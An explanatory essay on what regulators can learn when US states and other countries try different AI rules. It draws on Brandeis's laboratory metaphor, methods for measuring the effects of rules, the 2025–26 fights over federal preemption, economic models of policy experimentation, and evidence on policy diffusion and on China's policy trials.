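# What regulators can learn when different jurisdictions try different AI rules

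## What it means to learn from different AI rules

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in different ways. The European Union has one statute that sorts AI systems by risk. Japan relies mostly on guidance. The United States has no general federal AI law, and its states have filled part of the gap with their own. A jurisdiction is any territory with its own power to make rules, such as a city, a US state, a country or the EU. People who defend the variety among jurisdictions often say that it produces knowledge, because jurisdictions can try different rules, watch what happens, and keep what works. Whether variety does produce knowledge depends less on how many rules there are than on whether anyone can tell what each rule changed.

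### Brandeis's laboratory

The standard citation for this idea is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). In 1925 Oklahoma began to require a licence to make and sell ice, and a state commission could refuse the licence if existing plants already met local demand. The New State Ice Company, which had a licence, sued a man named Liebmann to stop him from making ice in Oklahoma City without one. The majority held that ice-making was an ordinary private business and that Oklahoma could not limit entry to it. It added that a state cannot rescue an unconstitutional law by calling it an experiment. Brandeis wrote in his dissent that a single state may "serve as a laboratory" and try new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

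Writers on AI policy still use the laboratory image. *Technology Federalism* (Kohler, 2025) describes US states as laboratories of democracy that regulate new technologies first when Congress is slow. But Brandeis's sentence contains two claims that should be considered separately.

One is that a state has the legal power to try something new, which is largely what the present American fight over state AI laws is about. The other is that nobody outside the state bears the risk. Whether that's true depends on what the state regulates. An Oklahoma ice plant sold its ice nearby, but a company trains an AI model once and then offers it everywhere. If one state's law leads the company to change the model, customers in the other forty-nine states get the changed model too. And if a developer in a lenient state releases a model that helps someone carry out an attack, the victims may live anywhere.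 Economists call the effects of one jurisdiction's rules on people or firms in another spillovers. Brandeis knew that state laws could have them. A year later, dissenting in a case about a Florida tax on chain stores, he described states competing to offer corporations laxer law.

Spillovers make an experiment harder to interpret as well as riskier for the neighbours. If Oklahoma's rule changes what people in Kansas buy, regulators can no longer use Kansas to estimate what would have happened in Oklahoma without the rule.

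Brandeis's sentence also leaves out who measures the result, and the ice case shows why that matters. The company's lawyers argued that the ice trade had visibly improved since 1925 and that the law deserved most of the credit. Liebmann's lawyers answered that the testimony about better ice and machinery came from the secretary of the ice makers' own association, and that the plants could and should have made those improvements before the law. Neither side compared Oklahoma's ice with ice in a state that had no such law, so seven years into the experiment there was still no estimate of its results. Neighboring Arkansas offered another promising comparison, because it had passed a similar act and its supreme court had upheld the price controls but struck down the power to keep new firms out.

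### What learning requires

No one can learn much from different jurisdictions' AI rules unless the rules really differ, someone measures an outcome, there is a comparison group, and a decision-maker uses the result.

Rules can differ on paper without differing in practice. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which placed a duty of care on companies that build or use AI for decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing, was often cited over the next two years as an example of an ambitious state law. The legislature postponed its enforcement to 30 June 2026 (Hayden, *Patchwork or Consensus?*, 2026), and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement built around notices to consumers (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The original duties never took effect, so although some companies may have prepared for them, regulators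 cannot observe what enforcing them would have done. Different state laws may also lead to the same conduct if companies follow the strictest state's rule everywhere. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) predicts that many builders of advanced models will do this.

What regulators can learn from a rule depends on what they measure. Hayden notes that some state laws make developers liable if they fail to set up protocols that keep companion chatbots from encouraging self-harm. The number of companies with such a protocol is a compliance measure, which counts what regulated parties did. The rate of self-harm among the chatbots' users is an outcome measure, which tracks the harm or benefit that lawmakers wanted to change. Compliance measures are easy to collect, and regulators routinely do so. But they tend to rise as soon as a duty exists, whether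 or not it helps anyone, and a state without the duty may have nothing to count.

Outcome measures for AI are still crude. One public candidate, the AI Incident Database, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up about 55 percent from 233 in 2024. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* and caution that such monitors give an incomplete picture. Over a roughly similar period, ChatGPT's weekly users grew by at least 80 percent, from 500 million to more than 900 million, according to a figure Hayden quotes. So incidents per user could well have fallen while the total rose, or people may simply have reported more incidents. In any case, regulators can't use a worldwide total to compare places that have a rule with places that don't.

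Researchers make that distinction with a comparison group, the people, firms or places not subject to a rule. They use its experience to estimate what would have happened without the rule. Suppose that self-harm among chatbot users fell by a tenth in California in the year after a new law. If it also fell by a tenth in Arizona, which had no such law, the law probably did little. If it held steady in Arizona, the law is more likely to have helped, provided that the two states would otherwise have followed the same trend. Subtracting one state's change from the other's is the core of a method called difference-in-differences. Without Arizona, the California figure is consistent with almost any explanation, as was the improvement in Oklahoma's ice.

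Someone with power over the rules also has to care about the answer. In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump ordered the Secretary of Commerce to evaluate state AI laws and list those that are "onerous" and conflict with a policy of minimal burden. The list must include laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. It may also include laws that promote innovation. These instructions don't require officials to measure a law's effects, such as the harm it prevented or the money it cost.

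### Rules for developers and rules for use

The chance of finding a comparison group depends heavily on who a rule applies to. A developer rule applies to the company that builds an AI model, as does California's 2025 law on transparency by developers of the most capable models. A use rule governs how someone offers or uses AI in a particular setting. For example, Utah's 2024 law, as Kohler describes it, required a chatbot to disclose that it was an AI if a person asked. If the chatbot provided the services of a regulated occupation, such as healthcare, it had to disclose this at the start of the conversation.

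Researchers can study the Utah rule by comparing patients in Utah, who got the disclosure, with patients in a neighbouring state without such a rule, since both groups could use the same underlying models in the same year. A rule for developers doesn't allow this comparison, because the same model reaches patients in both states whatever its developer had to do beforehand. Researchers would instead have to compare developers under the rule with those outside it, who are few and who differ from the others in size, skill and much else. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can generate it depends on the model's training data and safety tuning, which the developer controls, but the imagery can appear wherever people have access to the model.

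The two kinds of rule can overlap. Colorado's original act bound both builders and users. In 2026 Minnesota banned AI "nudification" technology, which adds realistic intimate body parts to a picture of someone, and set penalties of $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A company might find it simpler to change its image tool for everyone than to work out which users are in Minnesota. The state ban would then work much like a developer rule, and users in Wisconsin would make a poor comparison group.

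### Comparisons of legal texts

Most cross-country work on AI regulation compares documents. This is useful, but it doesn't address the question that the laboratory metaphor raises. For example, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores the AI policies of China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. It covers each government's whole collection of official instruments and ties every score to a particular provision. Its criteria include whether the provisions cover serious risks and whether the responsible institutions can carry them out. The paper states that the scores do not estimate enforcement success or policy outcomes. A high score therefore shows that a country has thorough rules on paper, but not whether its residents are safer than people elsewhere.

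Schwab and colleagues coded individual provisions in twenty jurisdictions that have no developer at the technological frontier. The provisions covered four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain conduct or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU no jurisdiction placed a binding duty on a model's developer to evaluate it. A survey that recorded only whether each jurisdiction had a rule on evaluation would have found agreement and missed large differences in the rules' legal force.

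This kind of mapping can show how rules differ. It can also help evaluators find jurisdictions without a given provision to use as comparison groups, because Schwab and colleagues record the confirmed absence of a provision as carefully as its presence. But it cannot show what effects the rules have. Someone who ranked the twenty jurisdictions by strictness and recommended the top one would be assuming that strict rules work, which still needs to be tested.

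### How much the rules differ now

US states are trying a narrower range of AI rules than the headline numbers suggest. States enacted 136 of the 1,136 AI-related bills introduced in 2025, and only 26 of those laws directly regulated AI companies, according to a count by the tracking service MultiState that Hayden reports. The GW Regulatory Studies Center counts more than 1,200 bills and almost 150 laws, possibly because trackers differ over what counts as an AI bill. Hayden analysed 276 laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33 of them, in 12 states, contained rules specifically for companies that develop or deploy AI. Many of the others have little to do with safety. For instance, 43 were budget laws that funded things like worker retraining, university programmes and wildfire forecasting. Ten laws in eight states dealt with chatbots, and 26 laws in 14 states dealt with automated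 decisions in areas such as hiring, insurance and healthcare.

Hayden wrote the memo for the Institute for Family Studies, partly to rebut the complaint that states are going in fifty different directions, and concludes that their laws express a growing consensus. That is a reasonable defence of state lawmaking, but it is in tension with the laboratory argument, because states that agree with one another are not testing alternatives. The small number of adopters leaves plenty of states without any given rule to compare with them, but a researcher studying one type of rule will often have only a handful of cases. The number may grow. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025 (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

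The contrasts between countries are larger. Prabhakar and colleagues describe most of them as they stood in mid-August 2026. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, prohibits some practices, sets duties for high-risk systems, and adds separate duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Its bans have applied since February 2025 and its general-purpose provisions since August 2025. A 2026 regulation revised the timetable for several of the high-risk duties. South Korea also has a comprehensive AI statute, along with policies to develop the industry. Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and sets no penalties for private companies. The UK leaves AI to the regulators that already oversee each sector. China has issued separate binding rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative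 AI that companies offer to the public.

Some of these differences in rules are very wide, but the countries also differ in their courts, markets, languages and computing resources, so a gap in outcomes between Japan and the EU could have many explanations besides the AI Act. Two neighbouring US states make a cleaner comparison, which is one reason researchers have a stake in whether American states remain free to set their own AI rules.

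### Why the variety may not last

Congress can override state law (preemption), and it has come close to doing so for AI. In 2025 Republican leaders put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans thought their own states had valuable AI laws and disliked the threat to internet grants. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had also opposed the ban, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

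President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Besides the list of onerous laws, it provided for a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. Listed states could also lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a uniform national framework that would not override state laws on child safety, data centres and the government's own use of AI.

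The administration followed up in March 2026, when the White House published its framework for Congress. In April the Justice Department moved to join a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026), and Colorado replaced the law before any court had ruled. The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the executive order with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. That is hard to establish for Colorado, because the governor had been asking legislators to rework the law since May 2024, long before the order. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement under which federal law would implicitly override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. In August, Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026) reported that the Justice Department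 had also backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban. The judge refused on 4 September to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited so long to sue, and xAI appealed.

None of this has the force of a statute, and Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has argued throughout that neither the president nor an agency can erase state law. Congress can, and a bill that would limit state AI laws is pending. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reports that the act would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate those who deploy and use AI.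 On 19 November Trahan called for a federal floor, which would let more protective state laws stand. Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but sees an opening for a federal standard.

The choice between these versions affects what researchers can learn as well as safety. The bill as introduced would let states vary their rules on AI use but stop them from trying new developer rules in the three areas it covers. A federal floor would still let states set stricter rules, and researchers could study what the extra strictness adds. But every state would have at least the minimum, so researchers would have to use earlier years or other countries as a comparison to find out whether the minimum does any good.

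## Whether separate governments have reason to experiment

Even if federal law leaves states free to experiment with AI rules, a state government still has to want to. Since 1980, economists have built models of policy in general which suggest that governments often won't. The economists treat a new policy as a gamble, work out what each government gains by trying it, and compare the outcome with what would be best for all the governments together.

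### Why a state might wait

Suppose that a trial of a new chatbot rule costs 6, counting staff time, companies' expenses and the damage if the rule turns out badly, and that its lesson is worth 5 to each of two states. The trial is worth running because the states would gain 10 between them. But a state that runs it alone pays 6 for something worth 5, so neither does. Both would benefit if they paid 3 each, but neither can make the other pay once the results are public. With fifty states, the lesson would be worth 250 in total, but a state running the trial alone would still pay 6 for a benefit of 5.

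A cheaper trial doesn't remove the problem. At a cost of 4, either state would run the trial if it were sure the other would not. But each would rather learn from the other's trial at no cost, so both may wait.

The politicians who decide whether to experiment also have careers to protect. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, was the first to model this problem. Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, credit the article with showing how office-seeking politicians become less interested in new policies when they can free ride. According to Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation*, politicians in Rose-Ackerman's model gain when their policies do better than their neighbours'. A governor whose experiment fails may therefore look worse than one who did nothing.

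Elections discourage experiments more when the incumbent is already likely to win. In one version of the model in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007), voters judge policies by their results, and an incumbent whose high-stakes policy fails loses the election. A governor with a 60 percent chance of re-election under the existing policy won't try a reform that has a 50 percent chance of success, but a governor with a 30 percent chance of re-election might.

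Rivalry between governors can also encourage or discourage experiments. Strumpf adds a bonus for the politician who outdoes a neighbour, such as a better shot at higher office. The bonus makes experiments more attractive if it goes to whoever runs the most successful one, but less attractive if it goes to whoever has the best results that year by any means, because the familiar policy usually does better in the short run.

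### Separate governments compared with a central one

Strumpf compares two regions that each choose their own policy with a central government that must set the same policy for both. Each region can keep a policy with known results or try one with uncertain results. The result it observes combines the policy's lasting effect with a temporary disturbance, so a single trial gives only a rough estimate of the lasting effect. The neighbouring region also learns from the trial, and it learns more if the policy tends to have similar effects in both places.

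The central government experiments more than the separate regions when this similarity is high enough. A uniform trial then suits both regions, while a region deciding for itself has more to gain by watching its neighbour. With more regions, less similarity is needed for the central government to experiment more. The result can reverse if there are two untested policies. A region learns little by repeating its neighbour's trial, so it may try the other policy. The incentive to free ride then produces the variety that supporters of states as policy laboratories hope for.

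Cai and Treisman drop the assumption that a central government must treat every place alike. They cite a 2003 survey of Britain, a highly centralized country, that found well over 100 pilot schemes in the previous five years, each limited to certain areas. Their main model has three districts and two periods. If a district tries a policy and it succeeds, that district keeps it for the second period and the others can copy it.

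Suppose a policy has an even chance of working, and success is worth 10 per period while failure costs 30 once. A district that tries it expects to gain 5 in each of two periods, which is less than the expected cost of 15, so it declines. But if the policy would work equally well in the other two districts, they would also expect to gain 5 each in the second period. The total expected gain is then 20, so the trial is worth running for the three districts combined.

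A national politician takes account of some of those gains, because winning requires votes from two of the three districts. But because two are enough, the politician can disregard the third district's interests and use it as a testing ground. If failure meant a loss of 50, the trial would no longer be worth running for the three districts together, yet candidates for national office would still propose it in one district on average. So Cai and Treisman find that separate governments tend to experiment too little and central governments too much. As the number of districts grows, each separate government becomes less likely to run a trial, and the expected number of trials levels off.

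They are also more pessimistic than Strumpf about whether districts will try a variety of policies. When one policy looks more promising than the rest, separate districts may all pick it and leave reasonable alternatives untried. Strumpf's regions try different policies because the two untested ones look equally good. Which result applies to AI rules depends on whether legislators think one option is clearly the most promising.

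As historical evidence, Cai and Treisman note that the United States was 23rd among the 30 countries then in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, to pass national laws on old-age pensions, disability benefits and survivors' benefits. Counting the first state laws instead moves it up only to about 18th. They add that local governments in a federation sometimes innovate first because they have blocked the central government from acting. Canada's federal government had tried for years to introduce health insurance before Saskatchewan did so in the 1940s. But adoption dates are weak evidence about experiments, because countries differ in much besides their constitutions and a country can adopt pensions early without testing anything.

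### Experiments that suit nobody else

Callander and Harstad's three-stage model has two states, each of which decides how useful its experiment will be to the other. First, each state picks a version of a policy, such as how strict a chatbot rule should be. Each state has an ideal version, and the further a version is from that ideal, the less well it suits the state. Next, each state decides whether to pay for an experiment that may make its version work better. Finally, both states see the results, and each adopts either its own version or its neighbour's.

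If the states could make a binding agreement, each would move its version partway towards the other's. The loss from a poor fit grows at an increasing rate with distance from a state's ideal, so a small move away from the ideal adds little to a state's own loss. It reduces the neighbour's loss by more if the neighbour's own trial fails and it has to borrow. But borrowing happens only when one trial succeeds and the other fails, whereas a state bears the poor fit whenever it uses its own version, so each should move less than halfway. If the loss rises with the square of the distance, each should move by p(1 − p) of the gap between their ideals, or at most a quarter of it, where p is the chance that a trial succeeds.

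Similar states move in the opposite direction when left to themselves. In the paper's numerical example, a trial costs 0.25 and has a one-in-three chance of success, which is worth 1. A state on its own would run the trial, because the expected benefit of 0.33 exceeds the cost. Once a neighbour is testing the same version, the state's own trial matters only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails. The expected benefit then falls to 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.22, which is less than the cost, so the state waits.

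The neighbour can prevent this by testing a version that the state would dislike borrowing. The state then gains from a successful trial of its own even if the neighbour's trial also succeeds, because it can use the version that suits it better. If the two states' ideals are 0.3 apart, for example, the model's equations put the best pair of experiments 0.17 apart, but states acting separately choose experiments 0.83 apart. Each moves past its own ideal, away from its neighbour, until the neighbour finds a trial worthwhile. Both would gain by agreeing to test the versions they prefer, but neither can rely on the other to keep the agreement.

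States whose ideals lie 0.5 apart have no need to distort their experiments, and on average they do better in this example than states with identical preferences. This contradicts the common intuition that similar states make the best partners in learning. When the ideals are less than about 0.24 apart, deterring the free rider is not worthwhile, so one state experiments and the other watches.

### A national rule as a contest

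Callander and Harstad next add a central government whose only power is to pick one of the two policies after the trials and impose it on both states. This alone does harm, since a state may have to give up a policy that works and suits it. But the states anticipate this. A state that runs no trial may have to live with its neighbour's failed policy, and if only one state succeeds, its policy becomes the national one. In the example with ideals 0.3 apart, this prospect narrows the gap between the experiments from 0.83 to 0.56 and leaves both states better off. States with more distant ideals may even move towards each other as they compete for the approval of the median voter, who will choose between their policies.

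Andrews (2015), in an account of the research written for Stanford's business school, presents this contest as the best way for states to fulfil their promise as laboratories. The mathematics supports that only under narrow conditions. With two states, the contest can help only if a trial is more likely to fail than to succeed. When success is likely, a state has less reason to run a trial because it expects that it may have to swap one working policy for another. The condition gets stricter as the number of states grows. With n states, the contest can do better than separate choice only if each trial's chance of success is below 1/n, which is 2 percent for fifty states.

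That calculation leaves out any advantage of having one rule. If states gain enough from sharing a policy, harmonization is the better choice in the two-state model whatever the odds. People who argue for a single national AI rule usually assume this gain is large. But their argument is about the drawbacks of having different rules, and it would hold even if states never learned from one another.

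Payment is a more reliable remedy for free riding. Callander and Harstad find that separate states can reach the best arrangement without harmonization if a state that copies a successful policy has to pay the state that developed it. In the example of the trial that costs 6, the second state would need to contribute at least 1 and would be willing to contribute up to 5. A federal grant for running trials could have a similar effect.

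Where a contest does make sense, Congress would have to make clear early that it will choose a national rule, then wait for results before choosing. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would instead cut off state trials that might have shown which developer rules to adopt nationally. A threat to override state laws regardless of their results doesn't create a contest either, because a state that expects to lose its law even if it works still pays for the trial but benefits only briefly. Executive Order 14365, which doesn't require officials to measure a law's effects, comes close to such a threat.

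Callander's example of a state policy that became national is health insurance. Andrews reports that President Obama and Democrats in Congress took elements of the Affordable Care Act from the system Massachusetts had enacted under Governor Mitt Romney. This shows that Congress can adopt a state's policy, but not that Massachusetts acted because it hoped to win a contest. The states had also made no commitment to adopt the most successful approach.

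A national rule can also outlast its usefulness. Callander and Harstad suggest that experiments stop after a central government takes over an issue, and that it may hand the issue back when conditions change, as they think happened with US welfare policy in the 1990s. Their reasoning favours national AI rules that Congress expects to revisit, because AI systems may change a great deal within a few years.

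### Who does the experimenting

States passed more than a hundred new AI laws in 2025, though they would have passed few if free riding were as strong as these models suggest. In *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, Tyler and Gerken (2021) argue that states innovate despite tight budgets and poor incentives because networks of interest groups, activists and funders do most of the work of enacting new policies and give politicians reasons to support them.

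Their example is Iowa, where Republicans won full control of the state government in 2016 and soon rewrote the rules for public-sector unions. The bill drew heavily on a proposal by the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council. An affiliate of a national network of right-leaning think tanks published briefs supporting it, and the Iowa chapter of the libertarian group Americans for Prosperity pressed legislators to pledge their votes publicly.

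Such networks can overcome free riding because they work across state lines. A national group that cares about chatbot safety everywhere would pay for an experiment that costs 6 if the lesson is worth 5 in each of fifty states. It can also spread the cost of research and drafting over many legislatures, and it can reward a politician for taking a risk that local voters might punish.

Regulators may learn less, though, because a group that pays to promote a law usually cares more about passing it than about finding out whether it works. The group starts in states where its allies hold power, so the states that adopt its bill differ from the rest in party and in everything that goes with party, which makes the law's effect hard to isolate. If the group promotes the same bill everywhere, researchers get several trials of one rule but fewer alternatives to compare. The group also has little reason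 to pay for a study that could embarrass it.

Tyler and Gerken's evidence doesn't establish how much anyone learns. They count any policy that is new to the state adopting it as an innovation, so a state that copies a bill and never checks the result still counts as innovating. The Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End* argues that many policies governments label as experiments have no design that could produce a decisive result, and that they serve to launch programmes that couldn't have passed in full. Federal agencies did much of the design work in the rigorous experiments that Wiseman and Owen describe.

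### How well the assumptions fit AI rules

The example of the trial that costs 6 assumes that the state running it bears the whole cost, which is roughly right for many use rules. If a state restricts AI in clinics, the effects fall mostly on its own patients and clinics. The first state to act may also have to defend its law in court, as Colorado and Minnesota did when xAI sued, while other states learn from the case at little expense.

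Developer rules are different, because a state can regulate a company that has no premises there. Gerken and Dawson, in *Living Under Someone Else's Law*, give the example of Vermont, which required labels on genetically modified food sold in the state even if the producer had no facilities there. A state without AI developers could likewise impose most of the cost of a developer rule on companies and customers elsewhere. If 4 of the 6 falls on outsiders, the state pays 2 for a lesson worth 5 and goes ahead, which happens to be right for the two states together. But it would also go ahead with a trial that cost 20 if outsiders bore 16. Cai and Treisman reach the same conclusion about pollution. Governments that can shift the costs to outsiders may run more experiments than a central government would, including ones that do more harm than good overall.

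It is harder to say how far the states' preferences differ. Hayden sees a growing consensus in their AI laws, and in these models similar states are the most tempted to wait for one another to experiment. Partisanship may weaken that temptation. If legislators in Texas put little weight on results from California, they have more reason to run their own trials, though fewer states then learn from each trial. Callander and Harstad's more specific prediction requires legislators to design a law partly so that neighbouring states won't want to copy it. Their paper is purely theoretical, and a researcher who found two similar states with very different AI laws couldn't tell whether this motive or an ordinary disagreement explained the difference.

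The models also assume that the neighbours can see how a trial went. Poor visibility has the advantage of discouraging free riding. In Callander and Harstad's example with ideals 0.3 apart, separate states do best if a copier can capture only about 84 percent of a success. Cai and Treisman add that a government may hide how it achieved a good result to keep looking better than its neighbours. An AI statute's wording is public, but a state may know much more than others about how it enforces the rule.

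With AI rules, even the state that runs the trial may not find out whether the rule worked, particularly if it measures only compliance. Suppose that in the original example there is only an even chance that anyone can tell what the rule did. The lesson is then worth 2.5 to each state on average, or 5 in total, so a trial that costs 6 is no longer worth running even if the states split the cost. Better measurement would make the lesson more valuable to both states, but the state that paid for it would again get only half the benefit.

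## Whether governments copy what worked

Other states benefit from one state's trial of an AI rule only if someone measures the result and their own legislators act on it. Political scientists call the spread of a policy from one government to others policy diffusion, and learning is only one possible reason for it. *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) gives the example of state lotteries, which legislators copied because their residents were buying tickets across the border. Those legislators wanted the revenue and didn't need evidence that lotteries benefited anyone. Legislators may also copy a law because it was a political success for the people who passed it. The number of states that adopt a law is therefore weak evidence of whether it works.

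### Children's health insurance

US states copied what worked in at least one programme. Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, studied the changes that states made between 1998 and 2001 to the Children's Health Insurance Program, which covers children in poor families. The analysis compares pairs of states year by year to test whether one changed its programme to look more like the other's. States were more likely to copy a successful programme than a failing one. They also tended to copy states with similar politics, populations and budgets, not just their neighbours.

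Success had more influence on changes that cut a programme's costs than on changes that raised them, and more influence on legislatures than on administrative agencies. Legislators may therefore pay most attention to evidence about policies that save money, and few AI safety rules save money.

Health insurance was also an unusually favourable case, because every state was working on the same problem at the same time and it is fairly easy to count how many poor children have insurance. Regulators have no comparable count of the harm that a chatbot rule prevents.

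### From neighbours to political allies

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, examined far more laws than Volden but had much less information about whether each one worked. Their data set covers 602 state laws from the 1950s to 2020, on subjects from bicycle helmets to voter identification, and shows when each of the 48 contiguous states adopted each law, if it did. Most of the laws come from a database built by political scientists, and the other 53 come from National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working papers in which economists studied their effects.

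To measure diffusion, DellaVigna and Kim take a state that has not yet adopted a law and find the nearest third of the other states. Suppose that 16 states have adopted the law. If five of them are among the 15 nearest, that is about what chance would produce, and the state's score is near 0. If ten are, the score is almost 1, because so many adopters would hardly ever be nearby by chance. A score near −1 means that far fewer of the nearest states have adopted the law than chance would predict. DellaVigna and Kim calculate similar scores with closeness defined by population and economy, by the Republican share of the presidential vote, and by which party controls the state government. They then estimate how well each score predicts whether the state will adopt the law that year.

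From the 1950s to the 1990s, distance was the best predictor overall. States tended to adopt what nearby states had adopted, while party control predicted adoption inconsistently. Since 2000 distance has mattered about as much as before, but party control has become the stronger predictor. Its coefficient, measured in log odds, rose from 0.17 in the 1990s to 0.40 in the 2000s and 0.64 in the 2010s, when the coefficient on distance was 0.42. When the party-control score rose from 0 to 1, a state's odds of adopting a law in a given year rose by a factor of about 1.2 in the 1990s and 1.9 in the 2010s. In the 2010s, a 5 percent chance of adopting would have become about 9 percent. The party-control result holds only for states where one party has the governorship and both legislative chambers. Among states with divided governments, adoption by other divided states does not predict adoption.

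Growing differences between what voters in Republican and Democratic states want seem to explain little of why legislators follow their party. When DellaVigna and Kim added survey measures of voters' policy views, along with migration between states as a rough measure of how information travels, the party-control coefficient for 2000 to 2020 fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. They also found that, since 1990, a switch from divided to single-party government has raised the chance that a state adopts a law associated with the new governing party, relative to one associated with the opposition, by about 2 percentage points over the next four years. Between 1950 and 1989, such switches made no difference.

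Partisanship can keep governments from adopting a policy that would benefit their residents, as happened with the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The federal government offered to pay the whole cost of covering newly eligible adults until 2016 and 90 percent after that. Democratic-voting states mostly accepted immediately, while many Republican-voting states delayed or refused, although a larger share of their residents stood to gain. When states first joined Medicaid in the 1960s, under a somewhat less generous federal subsidy, a state's voting record did not predict how soon it joined.

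### Whether effective laws spread differently

None of this rules out learning, since a legislature might learn mostly from states that its own party runs. A more direct test is whether laws that work spread differently from laws that don't. DellaVigna and Kim could test this only for laws that economists had evaluated. They rated a law effective if the research found that it improved a desirable outcome, and ineffective if the research found no effect, a harmful one or a mixture. Before 2000, party control didn't reliably predict the spread of either group. The coefficients were −0.15 for effective laws and −0.12 for ineffective ones, and neither was distinguishable from zero. From 2000 on, party control predicted the spread of both groups about equally strongly, with coefficients of 0.59 and 0.62.

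This finding is discouraging for anyone who hopes that good results will help a law spread across party lines, but the test is limited. It covers only 19 effective and 18 ineffective laws in the later period. It also compares how the laws spread, not how widely, so an effective law could follow party lines and still reach more states than an ineffective one. The ratings come from papers written between 2012 and 2021, so many legislators voted before the evidence existed.

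DellaVigna and Kim warn that their results on diffusion are mostly descriptive. Two neighbouring states may pass the same law because one learned from the other, or because the same lobbyist visited both. The exception is their study of switches in party control, which they designed to isolate a cause.

They also found that laws now spread faster. A typical state that had not yet adopted a given law had about a 3 percent chance of doing so each year in the 1970s and about 5 percent in the 2010s. Faster adoption is welcome if the law is good, but it leaves states less time to learn whether it is. New York, for instance, aligned its law on developers of the most capable AI models with California's before anyone could have measured the effects of California's law.

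### China's policy trials

China's central government avoids some of these difficulties. It organizes trials, chooses or approves the places that take part, and then decides whether to apply the policy nationwide. In most trials it assigns the places directly, so they can't wait to learn from trials elsewhere as an American state can, although roughly two in five trials are at least partly open to volunteers. China also has no opposing party whose results officials might prefer to ignore.

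In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) used 19,812 government documents to reconstruct 633 of these trials, which 98 central ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020. The subjects included carbon trading, crop insurance and business licensing. About 54 percent of the policies became national, so the trials were more than a formality. But Wang and Yang found that the trials tended to make policies look better than they were.

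In 80.7 percent of the Chinese trials, the sites were richer on average than the places that didn't take part, even though China's planning commission says that trial sites should be fairly representative of the country. In about half, the gap was too large to put down to chance. Career incentives explain part of this. Local leaders who took part in successful trials were more likely to win promotion, and leaders with better prospects of promotion brought more trials to their cities. Personal ties also mattered. When someone who had worked in a province became a minister, the ministry assigned 28.8 percent more trials to that province.

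If a policy works better in rich places, testing it there overstates how well it would work elsewhere. Wang and Yang show this with a reform that let provinces deal directly with counties, bypassing the cities in between. The first counties to try it were much richer than average. Richer counties gained from the reform while poorer ones grew more slowly, and Wang and Yang project that the average effect nationwide would have been about zero. An official who looked only at the early sites would have concluded that the reform worked. The trial later included poorer counties, and the government never made the reform national.

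Local leaders also spent extra money to make trials succeed. During a trial, counties spent about 5 percent more in the policy's budget category, and the increase was larger where leaders had stronger career incentives. Places that adopted a policy when it became national did not raise their spending in the same way. Trial results would therefore be misleading even if the sites were representative, because the results reflect both the policy and the extra money, while the rest of the country gets only the policy.

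Neither distortion would matter much if the central government allowed for it. To test whether it does, Wang and Yang looked for chance events that could improve a trial's results but had nothing to do with the policy's merits. One was a windfall from land. Chinese counties earn money by converting farmland for development, and how much they earn depends partly on how steep their land is and on national interest rates. If these factors doubled a trial county's land revenue in a given year, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. Another was a change of local leader during the trial. If the new leader's career incentives were stronger than the old one's by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much a quantity varies), the policy's chance of going national rose by 7.1 points.

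The land effect is small compared with the overall success rate of 54 percent, so the central government was not choosing policies by luck alone. But overall, the trials greatly exaggerated the policies' effects. Wang and Yang estimate that a policy's effect on local economic growth was 74 percent smaller in the places that adopted it at national roll-out than in the trial sites. A policy that seemed to add one percentage point to growth in its trial would have added only about a quarter of a point elsewhere.

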